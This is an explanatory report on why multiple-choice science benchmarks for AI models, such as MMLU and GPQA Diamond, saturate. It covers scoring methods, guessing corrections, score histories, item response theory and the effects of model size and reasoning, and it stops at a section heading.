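# Why multiple-choice benchmarks for AI models saturate quickly, and what saturation says about real capability

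## What is a multiple-choice science benchmark, and what is saturation?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that developers use to compare AI models. In a multiple-choice science benchmark, each question, or item, comes with a short list of possible answers, and an answer key gives the correct one. These benchmarks test large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and can answer questions in ordinary language. In 2020, most of these models scored close to what blind guessing would give. By late 2026, the best score above 95% on a test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. Researchers call a test saturated when scores get this high, though they don't all mean the same thing by the word.

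### From a question to a score

Here is an invented item of the usual kind.

> Oligomycin stops protons from flowing back into the mitochondrion through ATP synthase. A researcher adds it to mitochondria that are busy making ATP. What happens over the next minute?
>
> A) Oxygen consumption rises and the proton gradient falls
> B) Oxygen consumption falls and the proton gradient rises
> C) Both rise
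> D) Both fall

The answer is B. Mitochondria use oxygen to pump protons across a membrane, and the protons normally flow back through an enzyme that makes ATP, the cell's fuel. Oligomycin blocks that enzyme, so the proton gradient builds up until the pumping slows, and oxygen use slows with it. Option A would be right for uncouplers, another class of drugs, so a student who confuses them with oligomycin will pick it. Test writers call such plausible wrong options distractors.

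A tester's script pastes the item into a prompt and sends it to the model. The prompt in *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on each new model, asks for a last line with the word "Answer" and a letter. A recent model will usually write out some working first, perhaps pages of it, which nobody reads. The script searches the response for "Answer:" followed by a letter, and if it finds none, it tries looser patterns, such as "answer is B" or a lone letter at the end. It uses the last match, so a model that first writes "Answer: A" and then corrects itself to "Answer: B" gets the point if B is correct.

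Older tests did not have the model write out its reasoning. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) gave the model up to five solved examples, followed by a new question and the word "Answer:". They took whichever of the letters A to D the model rated most probable as the next word to be its choice. This is quick, but it can give the wrong result when a model answers in a sentence. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a response that begins "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article, not the model's choice.

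Searching the full text for an answer can also fail. In *ABCD* (2026), the main search pattern found an answer in over 95% of outputs for most models but in only 70–80% for two DeepSeek models, mostly because of formatting errors such as missing spaces. The script tried looser patterns on the rest and picked an answer at random when a model gave none, so a small part of any score depends on the script.

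Each item earns 1 or 0, and accuracy is the average. On GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 items, one item is worth about half a percentage point. Most models generate text with some randomness, so the same model may answer B on one run and A on the next, and careful testers run the test several times. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs most models on GPQA Diamond 16 times. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a public script for the same test, defaults to four runs. If a model picks B in three runs out of four, the oligomycin item adds 0.75 to its total.

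### What guessing is worth

Someone who picks answers at random will get 25% of four-option questions right on average. This score is called the chance floor. The three smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored close to this floor in tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, between 24.9% and 26.0%.

How much of a higher score could be guessing? Suppose that a test-taker knows the answers to a share k of the items and guesses blindly on the others. If the chance floor is c, the expected score s is

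s = k + (1 − k) × c

and solving for k gives the usual correction for guessing:

k = (s − c) / (1 − c)

On a test of 40 four-option items, a test-taker who knows 20 answers and guesses the other 20 will get about 5 guesses right, for a score of 25 out of 40, or 62.5%. The formula converts this to (62.5 − 25) / 75, or 50%, which is the share of items the test-taker knew. With five options, the same test-taker would score 60%, as Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026) calculate for medical and dental exams in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*.

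Schools have long applied the same correction in another form. Frary (1988) explains the reasoning in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*. A blind guesser on four-option items gets, on average, one right for every three wrong, so the examiner subtracts a third of a point for each wrong answer. In the example, the score is 25 − 15/3 = 20 points out of 40, which is again one half.

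The correction is most useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options. In June 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, rescaled the scores in its public ranking this way, as it explained in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. On raw scores, the four-option GPQA had looked easier than the ten-option MMLU-Pro, but after the rescaling it was the harder of the two. Llama 3 70B Instruct, then second in the ranking, scored 4.92 out of 100 on GPQA, equivalent to a raw score of under 29%.

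The formula assumes that people either know an answer or guess blindly, which Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called "usually totally implausible". A student who can rule out two of the oligomycin options and tosses a coin between the others will get half of such items right without knowing any answers, and the formula will count the student as knowing a third of them. It can also underestimate knowledge, because a good distractor may pull a half-informed test-taker below 25%. Frary considers the name "correction for guessing" a misnomer and warns against reading the result as the score on a test without options. An imaginary test-taker who knows half the answers and guesses blindly on the rest would score 62.5%, but a real model may reach that score by knowing fewer answers and ruling out more options.

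The correction for guessing also doesn't change how models rank. It rescales all scores on a test linearly, so the gaps between models and the random noise grow by the same factor. In simulations by Pink and colleagues, three scoring rules passed and failed exactly the same examinees once the pass mark was rescaled along with the scores. The correction changes high scores only slightly, for example from 96.3% to 95.1%. Artificial Analysis and Inspect Evals both report uncorrected accuracy on GPQA Diamond.

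### Why the format is popular

Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because free text is hard to evaluate and has no standard measure of quality. When models write their answers freely, somebody has to judge them. A script can mark thousands of multiple-choice answers in seconds, with no need to pay a biologist to read them.

Multiple-choice tests were popular long before language models because they were easy to mark. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, trace the format to a Kansas reading test of 1914 and the US Army's intelligence tests of 1917. Marking by hand limited its use until researchers working with IBM automated the process. Balepur and colleagues count 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on its GPT-4 model as multiple choice.

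A fixed answer key also makes scores comparable over the years, because checking a letter against the key gives the same result in 2026 as it did in 2020. Some questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test from 2025, instead call for a short written answer. Artificial Analysis has another language model decide whether each response means the same as the official answer, and in August 2026 it replaced that model with a newer one. Such a change can move scores even when the models under test are the same.

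This holds only if testers ask the questions in the same way. Hugging Face started its ranking because its team had found published scores nearly impossible to reproduce. Epoch AI attributes differences between its results and those of others to evaluation settings, and notes that testers often do not report which prompt they used. A table of scores from several developers' announcements is therefore weaker evidence than one in which a single tester ran every test.

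### What MMLU and GPQA contain

Two benchmarks recur in this report. The first is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2020. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional medicine, and extends beyond science to law, history and moral judgement. Students collected its 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and for the Graduate Record Examination, which many American graduate schools use for admissions. The test itself contains 14,079 of these questions, with at least 100 for each subject. Most of the rest serve as worked examples or for adjusting a model's settings.

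GPQA, the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark, published by David Rein and colleagues in 2023, is much smaller and harder. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 items for the benchmark. "Google-proof" means that a capable outsider should still struggle even with a search engine. In one item, the test-taker must use the lifetimes of two quantum states to work out how far apart their energies must be for a physicist to distinguish them. This requires a known relation between a state's lifetime and the uncertainty in its energy, plus a short calculation. Developers most often quote scores from the Diamond subset, 198 items that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong.

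Both tests have become less prominent. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score. Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond from its overall index in September 2026, though it still runs the test on new models. Saturation is the likely reason in both cases, but a missing score does not prove it, since a developer may also leave out a test to save money or to look better.

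### Three things people call saturation

When Hugging Face replaced the tests in its model ranking in 2024, it wrote that models were reaching the human baseline on MMLU and two other tests, and called this saturation. Others use the word when the best model's score gets close to the ceiling, the highest score that a correct test-taker could achieve. The ceiling is below 100% if some items in the answer key are wrong or ambiguous. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, emphasizes that a saturated benchmark no longer separates the best models, because their scores are so close that luck could explain the differences.

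These often happen together, which is probably why the word "saturation" covers them all. But any one of them can happen without the others, as some hypothetical tests show.

| Invented test | Items | Human score | Ceiling | Best three models | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geology | 500 | 65% | 97% | 84%, 77%, 70% | Models have passed the human score |
| School facts | 10,000 | 99% | 99% | 98%, 95%, 92% | The best model is close to the ceiling |
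| Chemistry | 200 | 85% | 97% | 61%, 60%, 60% | The test no longer separates the best models |
| Genetics | 200 | 70% | 96% | 95%, 95%, 94% | All three |

In geology, all three models beat the specialists, but the test is not saturated. The best model can still gain 13 points, and the seven-point gap between one model and the next is 35 items, which is too many to be due to chance. A headline saying that models now outperform geologists would be true, but the test would remain useful for years, or at least months.

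The school-facts test is easy, and people score close to the highest achievable score. The best model is within one point of that ceiling but still below the human score, which is possible because one point on 10,000 items is 100 mistakes. The other two models score clearly lower. The best model has little left to gain, but the test can still help someone choose among the three.

The chemistry models score far below both the human score and the ceiling, but they are about level with each other. The gap between 61% and 60% is two items out of 200, and another run might reverse the order. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and use the word saturation only when the leading models are also near the ceiling. A stagnant test may separate models again when a better kind of model arrives and scores well above the rest. On the genetics test, though, the ceiling leaves only one point, or two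 items, for any future model to gain.

From here on, a test is saturated when the best models score near the ceiling and it can no longer reliably tell them apart, as has happened in genetics. This definition doesn't include the human score. Akhtar and colleagues also leave it out, because human scores are often missing or inconsistently measured, and because a test can still separate models after they have passed people. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists the top three scores as 96.3%, 96.1% and 95.3%, a gap of about two questions between first and third. These results look much more like the genetics row than the geology row.

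## How quickly have models reached the top scores?

GPQA Diamond went from hard to nearly solved in about two years. When Rein and colleagues released it in November 2023, GPT-4 got 39% of the questions right. In September 2024, OpenAI announced a score of about 78% for o1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. That was the first score clearly above the 65% usually quoted for human experts. The latest top score from Artificial Analysis is 96.3%, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

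These figures come from three different testers. The best series from a single tester is in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, which ranks 138 models and model settings. GPT-4o (May 2024) scored 50.3%, followed by o1 at 73.2%, o3 (April 2025) at 84.1%, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) at 91.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (February 2026) at 95.5%. The share of wrong answers fell from about 50% to under 5% in 21 months, halving roughly every six months, even though the gains in score look smaller near the top.

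Then the top score stopped rising. By September 2026, Vals AI had tested more than a dozen models newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and none had beaten it. Meanwhile, other models caught up. Twenty-six entries in the ranking score above 90%, including GPT-5.6 Luna, which costs a seventy-fifth as much as o1 for input text.

### The other three tests

MMLU began at a similar level but rose more slowly. In September 2020 the largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% in tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. In December 2023 Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, just above the estimated expert score of 89.8%, after sampling 32 answers to each question and combining them. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with the usual five solved examples and a single answer, so one could also say that models first passed the expert score in 2024, when o1 reached 92.3%. That is still the highest score on sourc.dev's *Highest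 Benchmark*, a list of published results. The list is incomplete and its operator is unnamed, but it does suggest that MMLU scores have levelled off. GPT-4o is listed at 88.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, released almost two years later, at 88.3%.

Wang and colleagues released MMLU-Pro in June 2024 as a harder replacement for MMLU. They dropped trivial questions, added ones that need more reasoning, and raised the number of options from four to ten. Models scored 16 to 33 points lower on it than on MMLU, according to LLM Stats' *MMLU-Pro*. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, scored 72.6%. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark* is 89.8%, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

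Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025, has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, and only 24% of them are multiple choice. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI organised it, and nearly 1,000 specialists wrote questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports scores of 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 25.3%.

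At launch, the organisers thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that the record was still 48.4% on 12 February 2026, held by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think.

The current record on Humanity's Last Exam differs between sources. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the official ranking, has a top score of 54.8%, plus or minus 1.9 points. An earlier 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* has Claude Fable 5 at 55.5%, but only on the 2,158 questions that don't need an image. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model scored 59.0% without tools such as web search and 64.5% with them, according to figures R&D World (2026) collected in June. Zoom, the video-call company, started a separate ranking for models with tools, the *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*,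 because people kept confusing these different kinds of score. Zoom complains there that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all gave the wrong answer when asked for the record.

The table uses the official ranking for Humanity's Last Exam, because it covers the full set of questions and leaves out tools.

| Test | Released | First top score | First score above the expert score | Latest top score | Source |
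|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% (GPT-3) | 90.0% (Gemini Ultra, December 2023) | 92.3% (o1, 2024) | Hendrycks and colleagues; Google; sourc.dev |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 39% (GPT-4) | About 78% (o1, September 2024) | 96.3% (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) | Rein and colleagues; OpenAI; Artificial Analysis |
| MMLU-Pro | June 2024 | 72.6% (GPT-4o) | No expert score published with the test | 89.8% (Gemini 3 Pro Preview, November 2025) | Wang and colleagues; Artificial Analysis |
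| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8.0% (o1) | None yet | 54.8% (autumn 2026) | *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions*; Scale Labs |

By the definition used here, Humanity's Last Exam is not saturated. The best model in the official ranking leads the second by more than eight points, and both score far below the roughly 90% that Live Science gives for experts in their own fields.

### The same rise in biology

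These four tests mix many subjects. The broadest comparison for biology alone is *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (Justen, 2025). It covers 27 models, released between November 2022 and April 2025, and eight tests that range from genetics and cloning to virology and biosecurity. Justen ran each model ten times on each test.

The largest gain was on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virus laboratories. The best score rose more than fourfold over the period, and OpenAI's o3 did about twice as well as expert virologists. Several models also matched or beat experts on the biology questions in GPQA and on a set of cloning problems. On some older tests, including the biology part of MMLU, scores levelled off well below 100%. Justen took this as a sign that those tests were saturated and some of their answer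 keys contained errors.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped to create the virology test, reports in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities, while o3 got 43.8% on the whole test. The first model to beat the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024. SecureBio published the test in April 2025, more than a year after that model came out. Even so, o3's score was still far below the maximum.

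Since then SecureBio has put its results on a public dashboard, which covers models from nine companies on more than a dozen measures. SecureBio runs every model with the same settings and reports that the leading ones have passed its expert baselines. One stated purpose of the dashboard is to detect when a test saturates.

### What evaluators did about it

Vals AI has archived GPQA Diamond, citing saturation, and no longer runs it on new models. Its final results, dated 1 September 2026, support this. Only 5.3 points, or about ten questions, separate the first model from the twenty-sixth.

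Artificial Analysis has dropped MMLU-Pro and the original Humanity's Last Exam from its overall index, as well as GPQA Diamond. *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists all three as "legacy" tests. None of the nine tests in the current index is listed as multiple choice. Most of them require a model to do a piece of work, such as changing code in a real project or completing a research task on a computer.

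Not every test on the legacy list is saturated. Artificial Analysis retired Humanity's Last Exam when the top scores were far below those on GPQA Diamond, and replaced it with HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 of its questions. The exam's organisers have also been revising it. In September 2026 they released a new version of HLE-Rolling, which corrects faulty questions and replaces some easy ones with harder ones they had kept private. Scale Labs describes HLE-Rolling as a test researchers can move to once models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original, the point at which most of the remaining errors come from faults in the test.

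Retiring a benchmark can also leave its record of top scores out of date. The top three MMLU-Pro results at Artificial Analysis all belong to models from November 2025. Much stronger models have come out since, but Artificial Analysis most likely hasn't run the test on them, so a current model might well score higher than the 89.8% in the table.

### Can developers' own scores be trusted?

Much of the history above relies on announcements by companies with a commercial interest in high scores. Epoch AI checked whether such companies inflate their GPQA Diamond scores. It took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published score with the score from Epoch AI's own runs. The models were released between 2023 and 2025.

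| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

For each model, Epoch AI divided the difference by the standard error of its own score, a measure of how far that score might be off by chance. No difference came close to being significant, which Epoch AI defined as being so large that chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. The largest differences, for Llama and Mistral, were one standard error, which chance produces about a third of the time. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

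That is reassuring, but the check is lenient. The standard errors are 2 to 3 points, about what one would expect from chance in which 198 questions were chosen for the test. The developers and Epoch AI used the same 198 questions, so that can't explain a gap between their scores. With a standard error of 3 points, the method only flags gaps of about 6 points or more, and a company could add 3 or 4 points to its score without being caught.

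Six of the seven scores that developers reported themselves are higher than Epoch AI's, and across all seven the developers' scores average 1.1 points higher, or about two questions. This excludes Mistral, which had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside tester that Mistral endorsed. The difference could be due to chance, or developers may know the best settings for their own models, which would not be dishonest. Epoch AI notes that it looked at only one model per developer and one benchmark, and that its comparison would miss any consistent bias in its own method.

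Vals AI's results offer a partial second check. Vals AI measured 85.6% for GPT-5, 88.1% for Grok 4 and 69.4% for Llama 4 Maverick, all within a point of the developers' figures. But it measured 73.2% for o1, nine or ten questions below OpenAI's figure of about 78%. Differences in the model's version or settings may explain the gap, and both figures are above 65%.

The published scores are accurate enough to trace the history of these tests, since an error of a point or two is small next to a rise of more than fifty points. But an error that size could change the ranking at the top of GPQA Diamond today, where the first and third models are one point apart.

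Independent testers can only test what a company lets them use. Claude Fable 5 sends some questions flagged by its safety filter to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of the tasks that Artificial Analysis (2026) ran, mostly science questions from tests such as GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. So part of Fable 5's science score comes from the older model's answers.

### Do tests saturate faster than they used to?

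People often say that models reach top scores faster on newer benchmarks, and the most natural comparison supports this. MMLU and GPQA Diamond both offer four answers per question, and the best models started at about 40% on each. Models took 39 months to reach 90% on MMLU and 24 months on GPQA Diamond, even though GPQA Diamond's questions are harder. On Humanity's Last Exam, scores without tools rose from 8% to 59% in about 17 months, a faster gain in points per month than on either of the others.

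| Test | Months from release until a model passed the expert score | Months from release until a model reached about 90% |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39 | 39 |
| GPQA Diamond | 10 | 24 |
| MMLU-Pro | No expert score | 17 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Not yet, after 23 | Not yet, after 23 |

But the time to saturation varies more than is usually claimed. Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a short history of these benchmarks, puts it at one to two years for each test. By its own dates, MMLU took over three years, since it came out in September 2020 and models passed 90% on it "by 2024". The newest of the four tests has also gone longer without saturating than MMLU-Pro did.

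How long a test takes to saturate depends on how saturation is defined. For GPQA Diamond, it could be 10 months (a model beat the experts), 24 months (a model passed 90%), 27 months (scores stopped rising at Vals AI) or 34 months (Vals AI had stopped running it). Comparing MMLU's 39 months with GPQA's 10 makes it look as if tests are collapsing, while using GPQA's 34 gives the opposite impression. A fair comparison applies the same definition to every test. The most useful definition is that the top models are near the ceiling and their scores don't distinguish them, but that point is also the hardest to date.

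How good models are when a benchmark is released matters just as much. Gemini 3 Pro brought both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro to about 90% in the same month. MMLU-Pro appears to have saturated faster only because Wang and colleagues released it seven months later, when models were better. If Rein and colleagues had held GPQA back until September 2024, its first score would have been about 78% and it would have reached 90% in 14 months, with the same questions and models.

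Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, started with low scores. Before a question could go to human reviewers, the organisers tried it on several leading models and rejected it if they got it right. For multiple-choice questions, the models had to do no better than guessing. Out of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions* attributes the low first scores partly to this filter and warns against reading much into small gains near zero. Some of the early rise may therefore have been easy to get, since a question that stumped the models of late 2024 need not be hard for a model with different gaps in its knowledge. The filter also delays saturation, because a test that starts at 8% will take longer to reach the top scores than one that starts at 73%, even if models improve at the same speed.

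Results on these four tests indicate that models now gain points on hard academic questions about twice as fast as they did on MMLU between 2020 and 2023. Four tests are too few to establish a general trend, though, and all four are famous, so developers had strong reasons to do well on them. How long the next test lasts will depend on the pace of these gains and on how many of its questions the best models can already answer when it comes out.

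## Why do scores rise so fast?

The top score on GPQA Diamond rose by more than fifty points in a little over two years and then stopped rising. A test whose questions are all about equally hard will show this pattern even if models improve at a constant rate. The speed of the rise depends on how much the score changes for a given gain in ability, as well as on how fast ability is growing.

### How steady progress turns into a leap

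Item response theory is a statistical model that gives the chance of a right answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. It comes from educational testing, where, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, it makes it possible to compare students who took different exams. AI researchers have taken it up, and RAND, a research institute, has used it on biology tests. A common version is

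p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The other symbols are:

- p, the chance that the test-taker gets the item right
- θ (theta), the test-taker's ability
- b, the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability
- a, the item's discrimination, or how steeply the chance of a right answer rises as ability passes the difficulty
- c, the chance floor

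*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses this version, with c equal to 1/k for an item with k options and 0 for a free-response item. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is halfway between the floor, c, and 100%. The scale has no natural unit, and only the distance between ability and difficulty matters. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) explains that the simplest version, the Rasch model, estimates only ability and difficulty and gives all items the same slope.

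If every item on a four-option test has c = 0.25, a = 1.5 and b = 0, then a(θ − b) is 2.25 for a model with an ability of 1.5, and exp(−2.25) is about 0.105. Dividing 0.75 by 1.105 gives 0.68, and adding the floor of 0.25 gives 0.93, so the model will get about 93% of the items right.

Now suppose a new model comes out every year, each 1.5 units more able than the last. The table shows their scores on this test and on a second one whose items vary widely in difficulty, with a fifth of them at each of −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3.

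| Year | Ability (θ) | Score if all items are equally hard | Score if difficulty varies widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 26% | 34% |
| 2 | −1.5 | 32% | 48% |
| 3 | 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 93% | 77% |
| 5 | 3 | 99% | 91% |
| 6 | 4.5 | Over 99% | 98% |

On the first test, the year 2 model scores barely above chance. The next two models gain 30 points each, and the one after that gains only 6. Someone who saw only these scores would report a breakthrough in year 3 and a plateau in year 5, although ability rose by the same amount each year. On the second test, the same models gain about 14 points a year until year 5. Going from 40% to 90% takes about 2.2 units of ability on the first test and 5.2 on the second.

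The first test rises faster because an item reveals most about test-takers whose ability is close to its difficulty, as *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) notes. If all the items have the same difficulty, they become useful together and stop being useful together. According to the blog post *a benchmark is a sensor*, items of similar difficulty measure a narrow range of ability precisely, while items of varied difficulty cover a wider range but give noisier results because there are fewer items at each level.

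Real scores seem to follow such curves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gives each model one number for its ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, where a steep slope means that the tasks are similar in difficulty. Epoch AI, which publishes an updated version of this index, describes the slope as how quickly a benchmark saturates. On the common scale, the ability of the best models rose almost linearly, by about 0.55 units a year, even though most individual benchmarks saturated. That yearly gain is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

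Ho and colleagues left release dates out of the calculation, so they did not assume the straight line. They did assume the S-shaped curve, and that a single number can describe a model's ability. The second assumption is crude but works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted curves explained 81% of the variation on average. Still, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one with images.

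### Why the questions end up similar in difficulty

A test that models already pass is of little use, so many test writers first try out their questions on current models to find ones they get wrong. *KMMMU* (2026) describes an extreme case, a test built from Korean exam questions. Its makers began with 68,214 questions, removed duplicates and faulty images, then ran four models in turn and deleted every question that any of them answered correctly. This left 3,466 questions, about 5% of the original set.

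*ARCH-B* (2026), another test for models that can read images, used a milder filter. Of its 2,200 generated questions, it gave priority to the 1,013 that at most two of four models answered correctly. Humanity's Last Exam used the same kind of filter.

These filters remove the easy questions, and the need for a reliable answer key removes the hardest ones. For GPQA Diamond, both expert checkers had to get an item right, a rule that *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) records as the basis of the benchmark's answer key. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that many people can write and check easy or medium questions, but few can do so at the limit of a field. If no specialist can answer a question reliably, its key can't be trusted. The remaining questions are slightly too hard for the models of the day but within reach of specialists. Once models reach this level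 of difficulty, they start to improve on most of the questions at about the same time.

The width of the band in practice is less certain. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of every item in 25 benchmarks, mostly from the answers of 12 models of very different sizes. They then calculated how far the items would have to move, on average, to be evenly spaced between the easiest and the hardest. The average distance was 8% of that range for GPQA Diamond and 11% to 13% for the biology, chemistry and physics parts of MMLU-Pro.

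GPQA Diamond's items are therefore spread fairly evenly in difficulty, unlike those in the first imaginary test, which cluster at one level. But Sun and colleagues gave each benchmark its own scale, from its easiest item to its hardest, so a test that spans six months of progress could get the same result as one that spans six years.

*Lost in Benchmarks* (2025) puts questions and models on the same scale. The hardest questions in the benchmarks it covers rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while the best models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities well above 3.0. With the slope and floor from the worked example, a model with an ability of 3 would answer a question with a difficulty of 1 correctly 96% of the time, so by early 2025 the hardest questions were already little obstacle to the best models.

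The spread of difficulty may also help explain why models took longer to reach 90% on MMLU than on GPQA Diamond. MMLU mixes school-level and professional questions, so its questions probably vary more in difficulty than those in GPQA Diamond, which specialists wrote for other specialists. But the models tested on each also came from different years, and two tests are not enough to separate these explanations.

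### Has ability really risen?

A narrow band makes scores jump only if ability rises through it. Tests without answer options suggest that ability has risen. Most answers in FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, are large numbers or complicated expressions that nobody could guess. In October 2025 the best score on a single run was 29%, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). Epoch AI estimated that the share of problems solved would stay below 70% even if someone ran all the available models repeatedly and counted every problem that any of them solved.

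Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that models had reached 94% by September 2026. If Epoch AI's estimate was right, at least 24 of those 65 points came from problems that were out of reach for the models of 2025, rather than from fewer mistakes on problems they could already solve.

The multiple-choice format does not explain why scores rise fast, either. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between 28 benchmarks that have a fixed set of answers and 31 that call for open answers. The two groups were of similar age.

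### Larger models and more text

Developers have improved their models partly by using more computing power to train larger models on more text. GPT-3 was an early example of the effect of size, since only its largest version did clearly better than random guessing on MMLU.

*ThinkJev* (Ding, Yang and Liu, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on GPQA Diamond. When the models had to answer immediately, they scored 30.8%, 46.2% and 60.7%, respectively. The smallest model scored not far above chance, and the largest got nearly twice as many questions right. Size is the most likely reason for the difference in scores, because the models belong to one family and answered the same questions under the same settings, although developers do not always train small and large models in quite the same way.

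Ho and colleagues estimated how computing affects a model's score on their ability scale. They compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models of the same generation share training methods and data. On average, ten times as much computing added about 0.39 units, equal to roughly eight months of progress at the usual pace. It is well established that the same training recipe yields better models with more computing.

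The contribution of scientific text is much harder to measure. A model trained on more papers and textbooks should know more of the facts that GPQA tests, but the Llama comparison can't show this because it holds the data constant. Ho and colleagues also estimated the combined effect of all the other improvements. Their central estimate is about 0.3 units a year with computing held constant, more than half of the total trend, but results for the three Llama generations ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. This remainder includes better data, better training methods and anything else that changed. These figures therefore don't isolate the effect of scientific text, though it is reasonable to infer that it plays a role from how these models learn.

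### More reasoning before the answer

A model that must answer with a letter immediately has to work out the answer in a single pass through its network. If it writes out its working first, it can use each intermediate result in the next step. This helps a lot on questions with several steps, such as the GPQA item about two quantum states, but little on questions that only require recalling one fact.

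The best way to measure the effect of reasoning is to give the same model the same questions with and without it. Ding and colleagues did this on 117 of the 198 GPQA Diamond items. For the direct answer, they took the most probable letter, as Hendrycks and colleagues had done. For the answer with reasoning, they let the model write up to 4,096 tokens (about 3,000 English words) before taking the most probable letter.

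| Model | Direct answer | After reasoning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.8% | 71.8% | 41.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 46.2% | 73.5% | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.7% | 85.5% | 24.8 |

Reasoning raised the largest model's number of right answers from 71 to 100. The smallest model with reasoning got more right answers than a model almost seven times its size that answered directly. If all items had the same difficulty and slope as the worked example, reasoning would add about one unit of ability for the two larger models and two units for the smallest.

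The effect was similar on MMLU-Pro, where the largest model's score rose from 56.9% to 82.9%. The gain was small on questions that need few steps. For example, the score rose only from 85.0% to 86.4% when the task was to sort messages from bank customers by what they wanted.

Ding and colleagues also cut the reasoning short at several points to see how the answer changed. Across all 8,359 of their test questions, many of them not about science, Qwen3.5-27B got 62% right with no reasoning and only 63% after 256 tokens. Most of the gain came over the next 1,800 or so tokens, with accuracy rising to 69% after 512 tokens, 77% after 1,024 and 81% after 2,048. It ended at 83%.

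This cause has the most direct evidence of any considered here, because only the reasoning differs between the two conditions. The scores are not comparable with published ones, which usually come from tests that allow longer reasoning and cover all 198 items. The gain may also overstate how much reasoning raised scores historically, because Alibaba trained these models to work in both modes, and a model built only for direct answers might have scored higher without reasoning.

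### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

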